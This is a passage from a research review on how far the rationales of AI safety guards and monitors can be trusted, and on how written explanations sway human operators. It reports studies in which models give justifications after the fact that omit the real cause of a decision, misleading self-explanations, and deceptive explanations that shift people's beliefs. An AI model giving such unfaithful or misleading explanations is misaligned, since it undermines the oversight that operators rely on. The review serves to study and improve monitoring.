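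The explanation also depends on which layer and token are chosen. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention the graders' errors as a general phenomenon. A probe like that of Cunningham and colleagues takes input from every layer and combines many tokens, so an explanation of one activation would cover only a small part of the probe's input.

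Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given explanation. Munigety (2026) adds in *From Correlation to Cause* that a concept's appearance in an explanation is not evidence that the rest of the network uses it. Likewise, detecting a concept with a probe is not evidence that the rest of the network uses it.

A developer could try to bring w into the explanation by giving it to an Activation Oracle, which can accept vectors other than ordinary activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave Activation Oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, and the answers helped an auditing agent work out the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice. An oracle might likewise describe w, but it would describe what the probe responds to in general. The description could be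 confabulated, like any other oracle answer, and the developer would still have to work out which part of it applied to the teacher.

The reconstructor allows a more direct test, in which a developer could turn the explanation back into an activation and run the probe on it. If the score fell from 0.93 to 0.40, the explanation would have left out much of what the probe detected. If the score stayed high, the developer could delete the claim about storage and run the test again to see whether the score dropped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar edits to change Claude's answers, but not to explain a probe. Small edits might reveal little, though. In Denamganaï's experiment, changing one token moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, and the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the real activation.

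## Monitors that write their own reasons

A guard model can write a rationale alongside its verdict, so no separate narrator has to infer the cause. But the rationale can misdescribe how the model reached the verdict, and the model's training may do little to prevent this.

### Reasons before the verdict and after it

Call the conversation x, the verdict y and the rationale r. Guards produce the last two in one of two orders:

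reasons first: P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

verdict first: P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

A guard that writes its rationale r before choosing its verdict y can use the rationale to reach the verdict, but it may not. If P(y | x, r) is almost the same for every rationale the guard might write, the verdict depends almost entirely on the conversation x, and the rationale only justifies it.

If a guard model gives its verdict before its rationale, the verdict cannot be based on that written rationale. The rationale could still be accurate, because the model can draw on the activations it computed while choosing the verdict, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

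Developers often put the verdict before the explanation for speed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, timed two guards of the same size. ThinkGuard gave its verdict in about 38 milliseconds and took another 1,450 to explain it, while GuardReasoner, which reasons first, took 792 milliseconds to reach a verdict. The order is easy to overlook in a system's description. The guard in Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), *OMNIGUARD*, outputs a verdict, then the type of violation, then a critique, but the paper presents the critique as an intermediate step in the decision.

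Guards of both kinds often learn from rationales that another model wrote when given the correct label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object that this teaches a guard to justify a predetermined verdict. They add that reasoning guards generally come without any analysis of faithfulness.

Islam and colleagues' own guard, ARBITER, writes the strongest harmless reading of a prompt and the strongest harmful one, then compares them before giving a verdict. For the teacher, the first might be about preventing a fire and the second about stockpiling. An operator would see the innocent reading even if the verdict was "harmful", which is useful whether or not the comparison determined the verdict. Training still biases the comparison towards the reading that matches the correct label. ARBITER also lists the phrases behind an unsafe verdict.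 Researchers can check whether the verdict depends on those phrases, and Islam and colleagues report that it does.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Some rationales contradict the verdict next to them. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) describes guards that identify a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", and guards that describe a permitted request and then answer "unsafe". Its training method reduced both errors. The researchers had another language model write rationales, discarded those that misapplied the written policy or did not lead to the correct verdict, and trained the guard on the rest. Further training brought the activations behind the guard's reasoning and its verdict closer to the pattern found in consistent examples. An operator can often catch such contradictions by reading. But consistency is weaker than faithfulness, because a guard could react to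 the word "oxidisers", write a coherent paragraph about stockpiling, and still score well on consistency.

Other rationales contain false details. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, 2026) studied guards that explain whether a meme is harmful. They split each rationale into single claims about the image and had a model check each one. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote its reasons directly, the image supported an average of 73 to 81 per cent of the claims, depending on the dataset. A larger model from the same family did slightly worse.

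More accurate verdicts did not bring better rationales. On one dataset, letting the guard crop and enlarge the image raised accuracy from 66.4 to 78.9 per cent, but the share of supported claims fell from 73.3 to 71.4 per cent. Even when every visual claim was correct, guards sometimes flagged a harmful meme but misidentified the target or the kind of harm. They also tended to flag harmless memes more often than they missed harmful ones, and these false alarms matter most for someone like the teacher.

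Training can remove many of the false details. When researchers rewarded a guard for making claims that the image supported, the share of such claims rose to between 94.5 and 97.8 per cent, with no general loss of accuracy. The reward used the same kind of check as the test, so the guard may partly have learned to pass that check.

A good outcome does not show that an explanation's content was useful. In one experiment in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a guard sent feedback to an AI agent. When the feedback contained irrelevant text, the agent's safety score was 3.46 points higher than with normal feedback, but its task completion score was 10.49 points lower. The agent may simply have become more cautious.

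### The same guard with and without reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) provides the cleanest test of whether reasoning improves a guard's verdicts. The training data consisted of about 127,000 conversations with both labels and written reasoning. Na trained one version of a base model to write its reasoning and then a verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Both versions used the same data, optimizer and schedule, and Na ran each three times.

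| Base model | F1 with reasoning | F1 with verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. The scores here are averaged over three tasks: recognising harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. The difference for Llama is far smaller than the variation between runs. T5 scored seven points lower with reasoning, but Na gives this result less weight because models of that design can go wrong when they continue from their own generated text.

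Na also trained LeanGuard, a model with 395 million parameters that reads the conversation once and outputs only labels. It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, with about a hundredth of the computation. The two differ in design and pretraining, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. With the false positive rate fixed at 1 per cent, LeanGuard caught 44.8 per cent of harmful cases and the reasoning guard caught 10.1 per cent. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so make it hard for a strict threshold to separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

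Two further tests examined how the reasoning guard reached its verdicts. Na first had it write its reasoning several times for the same input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on only 5.08 per cent of inputs. Na then trained a linear probe on the guard's activations at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both at an early token and at the verdict. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the reasoning, which then serves as a justification.

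The training comparison is strong evidence that this kind of reasoning adds no accuracy on these benchmarks. The conclusion about justification is less secure. The guard's reasoning might produce the same verdict in every sample because it makes the same decisive point each time, just as adding up a bill ten times gives the same total. A stronger test would be to insert a contrary argument and check whether the verdict followed it. The probe may also have responded to an alarming topic, which is present from the first token, rather than to a verdict the guard had already reached.

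Equal accuracy also doesn't settle whether the rationales are faithful, because a rationale can correctly describe a verdict that the guard would have reached without it. Na tested only small guards on short labelling tasks, and acknowledges that reasoning may matter more when a policy has several interacting rules.

Liu and colleagues found a less uniform result with guards that had already learned to reason. They continued training the guards with either rationales or labels alone. F1 was higher with rationales by 0.54 points for the 1-billion-parameter guard and 0.66 for the 8-billion one, but lower by 0.20 for the 3-billion one. These are single runs, but they suggest that reasoning may be useful at some sizes.

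Na accepts that operators may want a rationale for an audit, and suggests adding one on request to the verdict of a label-only guard. A narrator would then again have to explain another system's label.

### Explanations decoded on request

RealGuard, built by Liu and colleagues, also produces explanations only on request, but it gives the model that writes them more information. The guard reasons without words, feeding its internal state back into itself as the next input up to six times before it outputs its labels. For an audit, a second language model called the audit decoder receives the conversation and these internal states, and writes a short explanation in about a quarter of a second.

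The decoder therefore narrates with access to the internal states that led to the verdict, but its training does little to make it report what those states did. Liu and colleagues trained it to reproduce shortened versions of the rationales in the original training data, which existed before the internal states did. The decoder's target text would have been the same even if the guard had learned to rely on some other cue.

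The language model Qwen3.5-27B, which had shortened the training rationales, also judged the results. It accepted explanations that were broadly consistent with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgment, even if they were brief or incomplete.

| What the decoder received | Acceptable with the 3B guard | Acceptable with the 8B guard |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and internal states | 86.45 per cent | 87.73 per cent |
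| Internal states only | 38.13 per cent | 58.95 per cent |
| Conversation only (one decoder for both) | 83.75 per cent | 83.75 per cent |

A decoder without access to the guard's states scored within four points of the full system, so the conversation accounts for most of the acceptable explanations. The states improved the score slightly, perhaps because they indicate which verdict the guard was about to give. People who reviewed 386 explanations agreed with the model about whether an explanation was acceptable in 94.8 per cent of cases. That supports using the model as a judge, but neither the model nor the reviewers tested what had caused a verdict. Liu and colleagues warn that an explanation's usefulness for review does not show that it is causally faithful.

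They also report a failure in which a user asked whether "digoxen" (digoxin, a heart medicine) is fatal, and the assistant replied that it is not. An overdose of digoxin can kill, but the guard labelled the reply unharmful. The decoder's explanation for this label was that the reply "provides factual information without any negative implications". The explanation is fluent, on topic and consistent with the label, so an operator who did not know the drug would have no reason to look further.

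Other guards that reason internally have similar limits. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, use written rationales only in training, so their guard gives an operator no reasoning to read. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, rebuild the reasoning as text after the verdict and measure how closely it resembles that of the guard's teacher model. The resemblance is high, but the guard often classifies prompts better than its teacher. When the two disagree, text that closely matches the teacher's reasoning could fail to explain the guard's verdict.

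### Evidence that models misreport their reasons

Researchers doubted models' self-explanations before these guards existed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards particular answers by adding cues to prompts, and the models' reasoning did not mention the cues. That same year, Lanham and colleagues altered models' written reasoning to see whether the answers depended on it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, later repeated the cue test and also looked at activations. When they added hints to multiple-choice questions, models from several families switched to the hinted answer and gave reasons that didn't mention the hint. A probe applied to the activations before any reasoning appeared predicted this as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than the language model.

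Other experiments changed models' activations to test whether early signs of a decision have any effect. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models choosing whether to call a software tool. A linear probe could often predict the choice before the reasoning began. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with the choice reversed it in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar interventions that pushed models towards wrong answers. Some of the resulting arguments used false premises, and others reached conclusions that did not follow from their premises.

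This is better evidence of justification after the fact than Na's probe alone, because the researchers changed the decision themselves and knew that the stated reasons had not produced it. The wide range also shows that many decisions did not change under this intervention. In the model that *Why2Speak* (2026) examines, the decision typically formed after the halfway point of the reasoning. The paper also cautions that a probe applied after the reasoning may pick up what the model has just written, so agreement between the probe and the written reasoning does not show that the stated reason existed beforehand.

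The tests also have weaknesses. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer when someone removes a comma. So if a guard changes its verdict after a researcher deletes the reason it cited, the change in wording alone might be responsible. A model may also keep its answer without the relevant words because it can rely on information from its training.

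### Predicting a model from its explanation

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that tests with planted cues are losing their value because newer models are less easily misled by them. Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

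1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
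4. The original model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The simulatability gain is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy, and the normalised gain divides it by the largest improvement possible:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 800 of 1,000 cases right without explanations and 860 right with them, the gain is 6 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent, because errors fall from 200 to 140. This is a net reduction, so the explanations could have corrected 100 predictions and spoiled 40 others.

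Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations made every model's answers easier to predict, with a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and a normalised gain of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always answer consistently. For one model, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8 per cent, and the actual result was 35.6 per cent. Hong and Roth (2026) also obtained positive results in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using altered questions written by language models.

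To find out whether the benefit came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a normalised gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This difference is a small part of the total gain, which for the GPT-5 family was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. Most of the benefit came from things that another capable language model could work out from the question and the answer. An outside narrator could probably provide a similar benefit for a guard that judges cases much as the narrator does, but a probe may respond to cues that no language model would identify.

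Some explanations were also what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Across the ten models for which they list the rate, it ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, and it was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2.

One of these cases was a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, saying it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounded reasonable and fitted the first answer, and only the second case showed that something else had influenced the choice.

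### Average usefulness and individual flags

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because the tests measure different things. Tests with planted cues check whether an explanation omits a cause, while simulatability tests check whether the stated reasons help predict the model's behavior in similar cases. An explanation can do well on simulatability and still omit a cause. For example, a guard might accurately report that it is more likely to flag requests for synthesis instructions, but never mention that an unusual prompt format has the same effect. This explanation would help an operator predict the guard's behavior in most conversations, but would mislead them about the few in which the format caused the flag.

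Mayne and colleagues also used simpler material than most monitors handle. Six of their seven datasets describe a person in a short list of features, and every question has two possible answers. The models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons, but an AI agent explaining its own suspicious behaviour may have one. The normalised gain was 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas, which are arguably closer to judgments about harm.

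The greatest difficulty for operators is that flagged conversations are rare and unusual. Suppose a guard's explanations are highly misleading in 7 per cent of all conversations, and the guard flags 1 per cent of them. The average would be the same whether all or none of the flagged conversations were among that 7 per cent. Misleading explanations are likely in false alarms, because there are no good reasons for the verdict. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. An operator would need the rate of misleading explanations among flagged conversations, which their study did not measure.

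## How written reasons change judgments

A rationale can help an operator tell correct flags from false ones, or it can make the operator more willing to act on any flag. In a simple test, the second effect can look like the first, because someone who acts on more flags also catches more harm.

### Discrimination and readiness to act

Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no judgments. Suppose an operator either acts on a flag, for example by suspending the user's account, or dismisses it. The hit rate H is the share of correct flags that the operator acts on, and the false acceptance rate F is the share of false flags that the operator acts on. Two measures follow from these rates:

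d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z gives the point on a standard normal curve that has a given share of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 if the operator acts on correct and false flags equally often, and it grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The criterion, c, is negative if the operator tends to act on flags and positive if the operator tends to dismiss them. Both formulas assume that the operator's impressions of correct flags and of false flags follow normal curves of equal width.

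The invented figures below describe an operator who first works with scores alone and then with scores and rationales:

| | Score alone | Score and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| False acceptance rate F | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Discrimination d′ | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Criterion c | −0.16 | −0.49 |

The rationales barely changed the operator's ability to tell correct flags from false ones, but they made the operator more likely to act on a flag. A developer who looked only at the hit rate would see an eight-point improvement. If there were equal numbers of correct and false flags, however, the operator's accuracy would fall from 75 to 73 per cent, a drop that a small experiment could easily miss.

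In practice, most flags are false. In the earlier example, with 80 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, this operator would catch about 6 more harmful conversations and take about 1,200 more wrongful actions, or nearly 190 for each extra catch. That trade might be acceptable if the harm were a weapon and the action were a brief second look. But the rationales gave the operator no better grounds for accepting that trade, and deciding to be less strict would have had the same effect.

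### Explanations and accuracy

Researchers were testing explanations of AI predictions well before language models wrote them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists 29 such experiments, most of which used highlighted words or lists of influential features. In eight of them, a person and an AI system together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In three of those eight, the pair also outperformed both when the person saw only the prediction and a confidence score. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues likewise found that adding such explanations to a prediction often doesn't make people's decisions more accurate.

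Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested prose explanations with 320 people. They showed participants short tables of facts about students or workers and asked whether each student had passed a class, or whether each worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone also saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the other three also saw explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

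Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = .44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. Reliance did differ, with people following the prediction more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none (p = .03). The persuasive style showed a similar increase, but it was not significant. The extreme style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A developer therefore cannot prevent extra reliance just by telling a narrator to use a neutral tone.

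Further analysis suggested why the extra reliance had not improved accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its mistakes. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on correct ones, and sometimes more. This resembles the operator in the table, or a slightly worse case in which discrimination also falls. However, Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they do not report d′ or c.

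### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of an explanation can depend heavily on the task. Their first two studies used visual puzzles in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing panel from eight options.

In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI system's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a paragraph by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that affected the answer.

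| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0 per cent | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8 per cent | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8 per cent | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but not confidence. The explanation produced a small but statistically significant rise in confidence (p = .010), with no improvement in accuracy. An operator in this position would feel surer after reading a rationale but would be no more likely to be right. That could matter if the operator's confidence determined whether a colleague checked the judgment.

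In the second study, 100 new students each solved ten puzzles with one kind of support. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They measured how often students agreed with the AI's correct answers and how often they recovered from its errors, meaning that they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. Agreement was 84.2 per cent with a language model's explanation and 75.8 per cent with a list of the probabilities the AI assigned to each option. Recovery was 16.2 per cent with the explanation and 37.5 per cent with the list.

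The gap in recovery is large, but the differences among the four kinds of AI support were not quite statistically significant (p = .055), and each group had only 20 people. The explanations also may not have caused the whole gap, because the two groups used different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations in one group, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the answers and probabilities in the other.

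Overall accuracy, calculated from the two rates, was 57.0 per cent with explanations and 60.5 per cent with probabilities. This difference is much smaller than the gap in error recovery because the AI was right on most of the puzzles. If it had been right only 0.8 per cent of the time, as in the example with 10,079 flags, and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 17 per cent with explanations and 38 per cent with probabilities. People would probably grow more sceptical of such an unreliable system, so these are not forecasts. But they show that a serious loss of error recovery can look minor in an experiment where the AI is mostly correct.

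The third study gave the opposite result. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and again six were right and four were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with correct answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5 per cent | 27.5 per cent | 48.5 per cent |
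| A language model's explanation | 89.2 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 72.5 per cent |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3 per cent | 36.2 per cent | 55.5 per cent |
| Probabilities | 55.0 per cent | 35.0 per cent | 47.0 per cent |

The language model's explanations raised both agreement and recovery. If they had only made students readier to accept the AI's answers, agreement would have risen but recovery would have fallen, so they must have helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. The students who read them were also the only group to do better than the AI did alone, though they failed to correct more than half of its errors.

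The advantage in accuracy is statistically strong (p < .001 against each of the other groups). The evidence on recovery is a little less clear, because Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, one of which may be a copying error. The percentages are consistent with one another.

The studies differed in several ways, including the task, the language model and the quality of the explanations. One possible cause is that an LSAT question and its explanation are both text, whereas a reader has to turn a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less informative in the third study, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. The paper's first version had "persuasion paradox" in its title. The revised title recommends different strategies for different tasks, which fits the three studies better.

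A safety alert shares features with both tasks. The conversation is text, so an operator can compare a rationale's description with it directly. But unlike the LSAT student, who has everything needed to reach the right answer, an operator reading the chemistry teacher's questions does not know who is asking or why.

### Reasons for wrong conclusions

A narrator that explains a false alarm has to justify a wrong conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how readers respond to such text. They asked 589 people to rate their belief in 20 news headlines from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the labels, while the other also saw explanations by GPT-3,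 which had been given the label and completed a sentence such as "This is FALSE because".

Without an explanation, a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, more than 40 per cent in each case. The researchers kept only the most relevant and least repetitive of GPT-3's explanations, so typical ones might have had smaller effects.

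The explanations for wrong labels also changed people's ratings more than the honest explanations did. This comparison is less convincing because the researchers had not planned it and the wrong labels left more room for ratings to change. Someone who already believes a true headline cannot believe it much more after an honest explanation, but can easily come to doubt it after an explanation for a wrong label.

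People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected by the explanations. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading an explanation for it. This suggests that feeling knowledgeable about chemistry does little to protect an operator from a bad rationale about it. Real expertise might still help, since participants rated their own knowledge.

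The logic of the explanations had some effect on belief. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically invalid if its claims could be true without making the label true. Their preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was invalid. For true headlines, the difference was similar but not significant. Readers can thus notice some gaps in an argument without knowing whether its facts are true. An example of such a gap is "Oxidisers can be dangerous, so this user is stockpiling precursors."

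The preprint also covers trivia, and one of its trivia examples is wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but black boxes are bright orange. This error does not affect the results above, which come only from headlines.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers.

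Being able to ask questions may not help people spot a bad argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five questions on science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. On the last question, it always opposed the student's own answer. It persuaded the student 76 per cent of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 82 per cent when it argued for a wrong one. The difference was not significant, so the students showed essentially no ability to tell good advice from bad on that question.

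These conditions favoured the model because the researchers had told it to persuade, allowed it to lie, and chosen a last question that the student had been unsure about. A narrator has no such instructions, but an operator who is not a chemist may be just as unsure about a chemistry alert.

Feedback partly protected the students. They learned the correct answer after each conversation, and those whose assistant had been wrong four times in a row followed it less on the fifth question than those whose assistant had always been right (61 against 95 per cent). When Jones and colleagues gave no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment also received feedback after every decision. An operator may never learn whether the chemistry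 teacher was really a teacher, so over-reliance could be worse at work than in that experiment.

### Formats that people like

Developers could respond by giving rationales more structure, such as headings, a plan or numbered sub-questions. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for a language model's reasoning with 50 participants. GPT-5 solved the same problems in every format, and the researchers inserted one error into some of the solutions. Participants had to say whether a solution contained an error and, if so, where.

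| Format | Preferred it overall | Saw an error in a correct solution | Found the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 95.5 per cent |
| A plan, then its execution | 26 per cent | 19.2 per cent | 57.1 per cent |
| A series of smaller problems | 22 per cent | 20.8 per cent | 90.5 per cent |
| A general template, then its application | 14 per cent | 17.4 per cent | 52.2 per cent |

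The other two formats were a direct answer and a majority vote among several solutions. More participants chose the plan format than any other, but they found errors in it far less often than in plain steps. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but they also saw nonexistent errors in it most often.

The differences in imagined errors may be due to chance. The rates for plain steps and smaller problems are consistent with 2 mistakes in 26 correct solutions and 5 in 24, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for them. The gap between plain steps and the plan in finding real errors is much larger, but the researchers could insert errors into the fact-based problems in only two of the formats, so they did not test every format on the same errors. The study at least gives developers a reason not to choose a layout for rationales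 by asking operators which one they like.

### Why a reason might persuade

Three effects from psychology could explain why people follow a prediction more often when it comes with reasons.

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason and pay little attention to its content. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. Some requests included no reason, some included a real one, and some included a placebo reason, which has the form of a reason but adds no information. The favour counted as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if they had more.

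| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 per cent | 24 per cent |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93 per cent | 24 per cent |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94 per cent | 42 per cent |

The placebo worked as well as the real reason for small favours but had no effect for large ones. The groups for small favours had only 15 or 16 people, so the famous difference is that 14 out of 15 people complied rather than 9 out of 15. A 2024 post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, notes that the paper has more than 1,500 citations and that many writers repeat its result without scepticism. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), people complied less when given some reasons than others, which suggests that they were listening to the content.

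A narrator can easily produce a placebo reason, such as "the monitor flagged this conversation because it matched patterns associated with chemical weapons", which only repeats that a weapons monitor raised a flag. Whether it would sway an operator may depend on how much effort the decision takes. Acting against the teacher has serious consequences for the teacher, but it may take an operator with hundreds of alerts only one click, which would make it more like the small favour.

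The second effect is that explaining something makes people believe it more. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility, and found that they became more confident it was true. Koehler proposes that people temporarily assume the possibility is true to do the task, and then judge how well it fits the evidence. Hirt and a co-author describe the same pattern for future events. Participants who explained how a hypothetical outcome might happen rated it as more likely than participants who had not.

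In those experiments people produced the explanations themselves, whereas an operator reads one. But research that Tešić and Hahn summarise shows that receiving an explanation also increases confidence, and that people find simple explanations easier to believe. An operator who reads "consistent with stockpiling precursors" may read the teacher's questions assuming this is true. The question about how long an opened bottle lasts then seems to fit, though it would fit equally well for an operator who started from "consistent with reorganising a school stockroom".

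The third is fluency, the ease with which people process a statement. Familiar statements are easier to process, and Danry and colleagues cite research showing that people believe false information more after seeing it repeatedly. Narrators tend to reuse phrases, so an operator who has read "consistent with stockpiling" in 50 alerts may find it more convincing in the fifty-first, even if none of the first 50 users was stockpiling.

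None of the recent experiments isolated these causes, but their results limit what each cause can explain. Invalid explanations worked less well than valid ones on Danry and colleagues' false headlines, so the mere presence of a reason was not enough. Fluency is unlikely to explain why explanations for wrong labels had more effect than honest ones, because the two sets had similar lengths and reading levels. Koehler's account fits Marusich and colleagues' finding that reliance increased on both correct and wrong predictions, but it does not explain why the LSAT students became better at rejecting wrong answers.

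### Whether the reader can check the reason

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. Their main example is deciding whether a maze has a path to the exit. Solving the maze takes a long search, but if the AI draws a path, a person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of the 29 experiments listed. These were the same five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. One of the five used mazes, and others used questions for which the explanation gave evidence that settled the answer. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow this check, because a reviewer can praise the special effects and still hate the film.

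Checking can also work in only one direction. If the AI draws a path that crosses a wall, the person knows that this path fails but not whether another exists. What people need to see also depends on how the task is worded. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them proves little, and Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest path to all three.

The newer experiments partly support this account. Marusich and colleagues' explanations did not improve accuracy, and a table of a student's family details and study habits cannot confirm that the student passed. Danry and colleagues' readers could not check the facts behind a headline, but they could check whether an argument supported its conclusion, and invalid arguments were less effective. Participants easily located errors in Lim and colleagues' plain steps, which also fits because Fok and Weld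 hold that presentation affects how easy an explanation is to check.

Cohen and colleagues' results fit less well. They took their expert explanations from an earlier LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and these helped only modestly. Fok and Weld had classified the explanations in that experiment as impossible to use for checking. But ChatGPT-5's explanations helped a great deal with the same kind of question. Perhaps they set out each step clearly enough for a student to find the faulty one, in which case whether an explanation can be checked depends on the particular text rather than the type of task. In the visual puzzles, the explanations did not help, even though a reader could in principle compare a statement about the number of shapes with the picture.

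Both results fit the account if the LSAT explanations were easy to check and the puzzle explanations hard, but researchers could make this kind of assumption after any result. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations in their list allowed verification, and the results of those experiments were already published. A stricter test would measure how quickly and accurately people can check each explanation, and use this to predict its effect on decisions before anyone runs the main experiment. Students in Jones and colleagues' study could have worked through the arguments about physics and probability themselves, but arguments for false answers persuaded them as often as arguments for true ones. Being able to check an explanation is of little use to people who lack the knowledge, time or motivation to do it.

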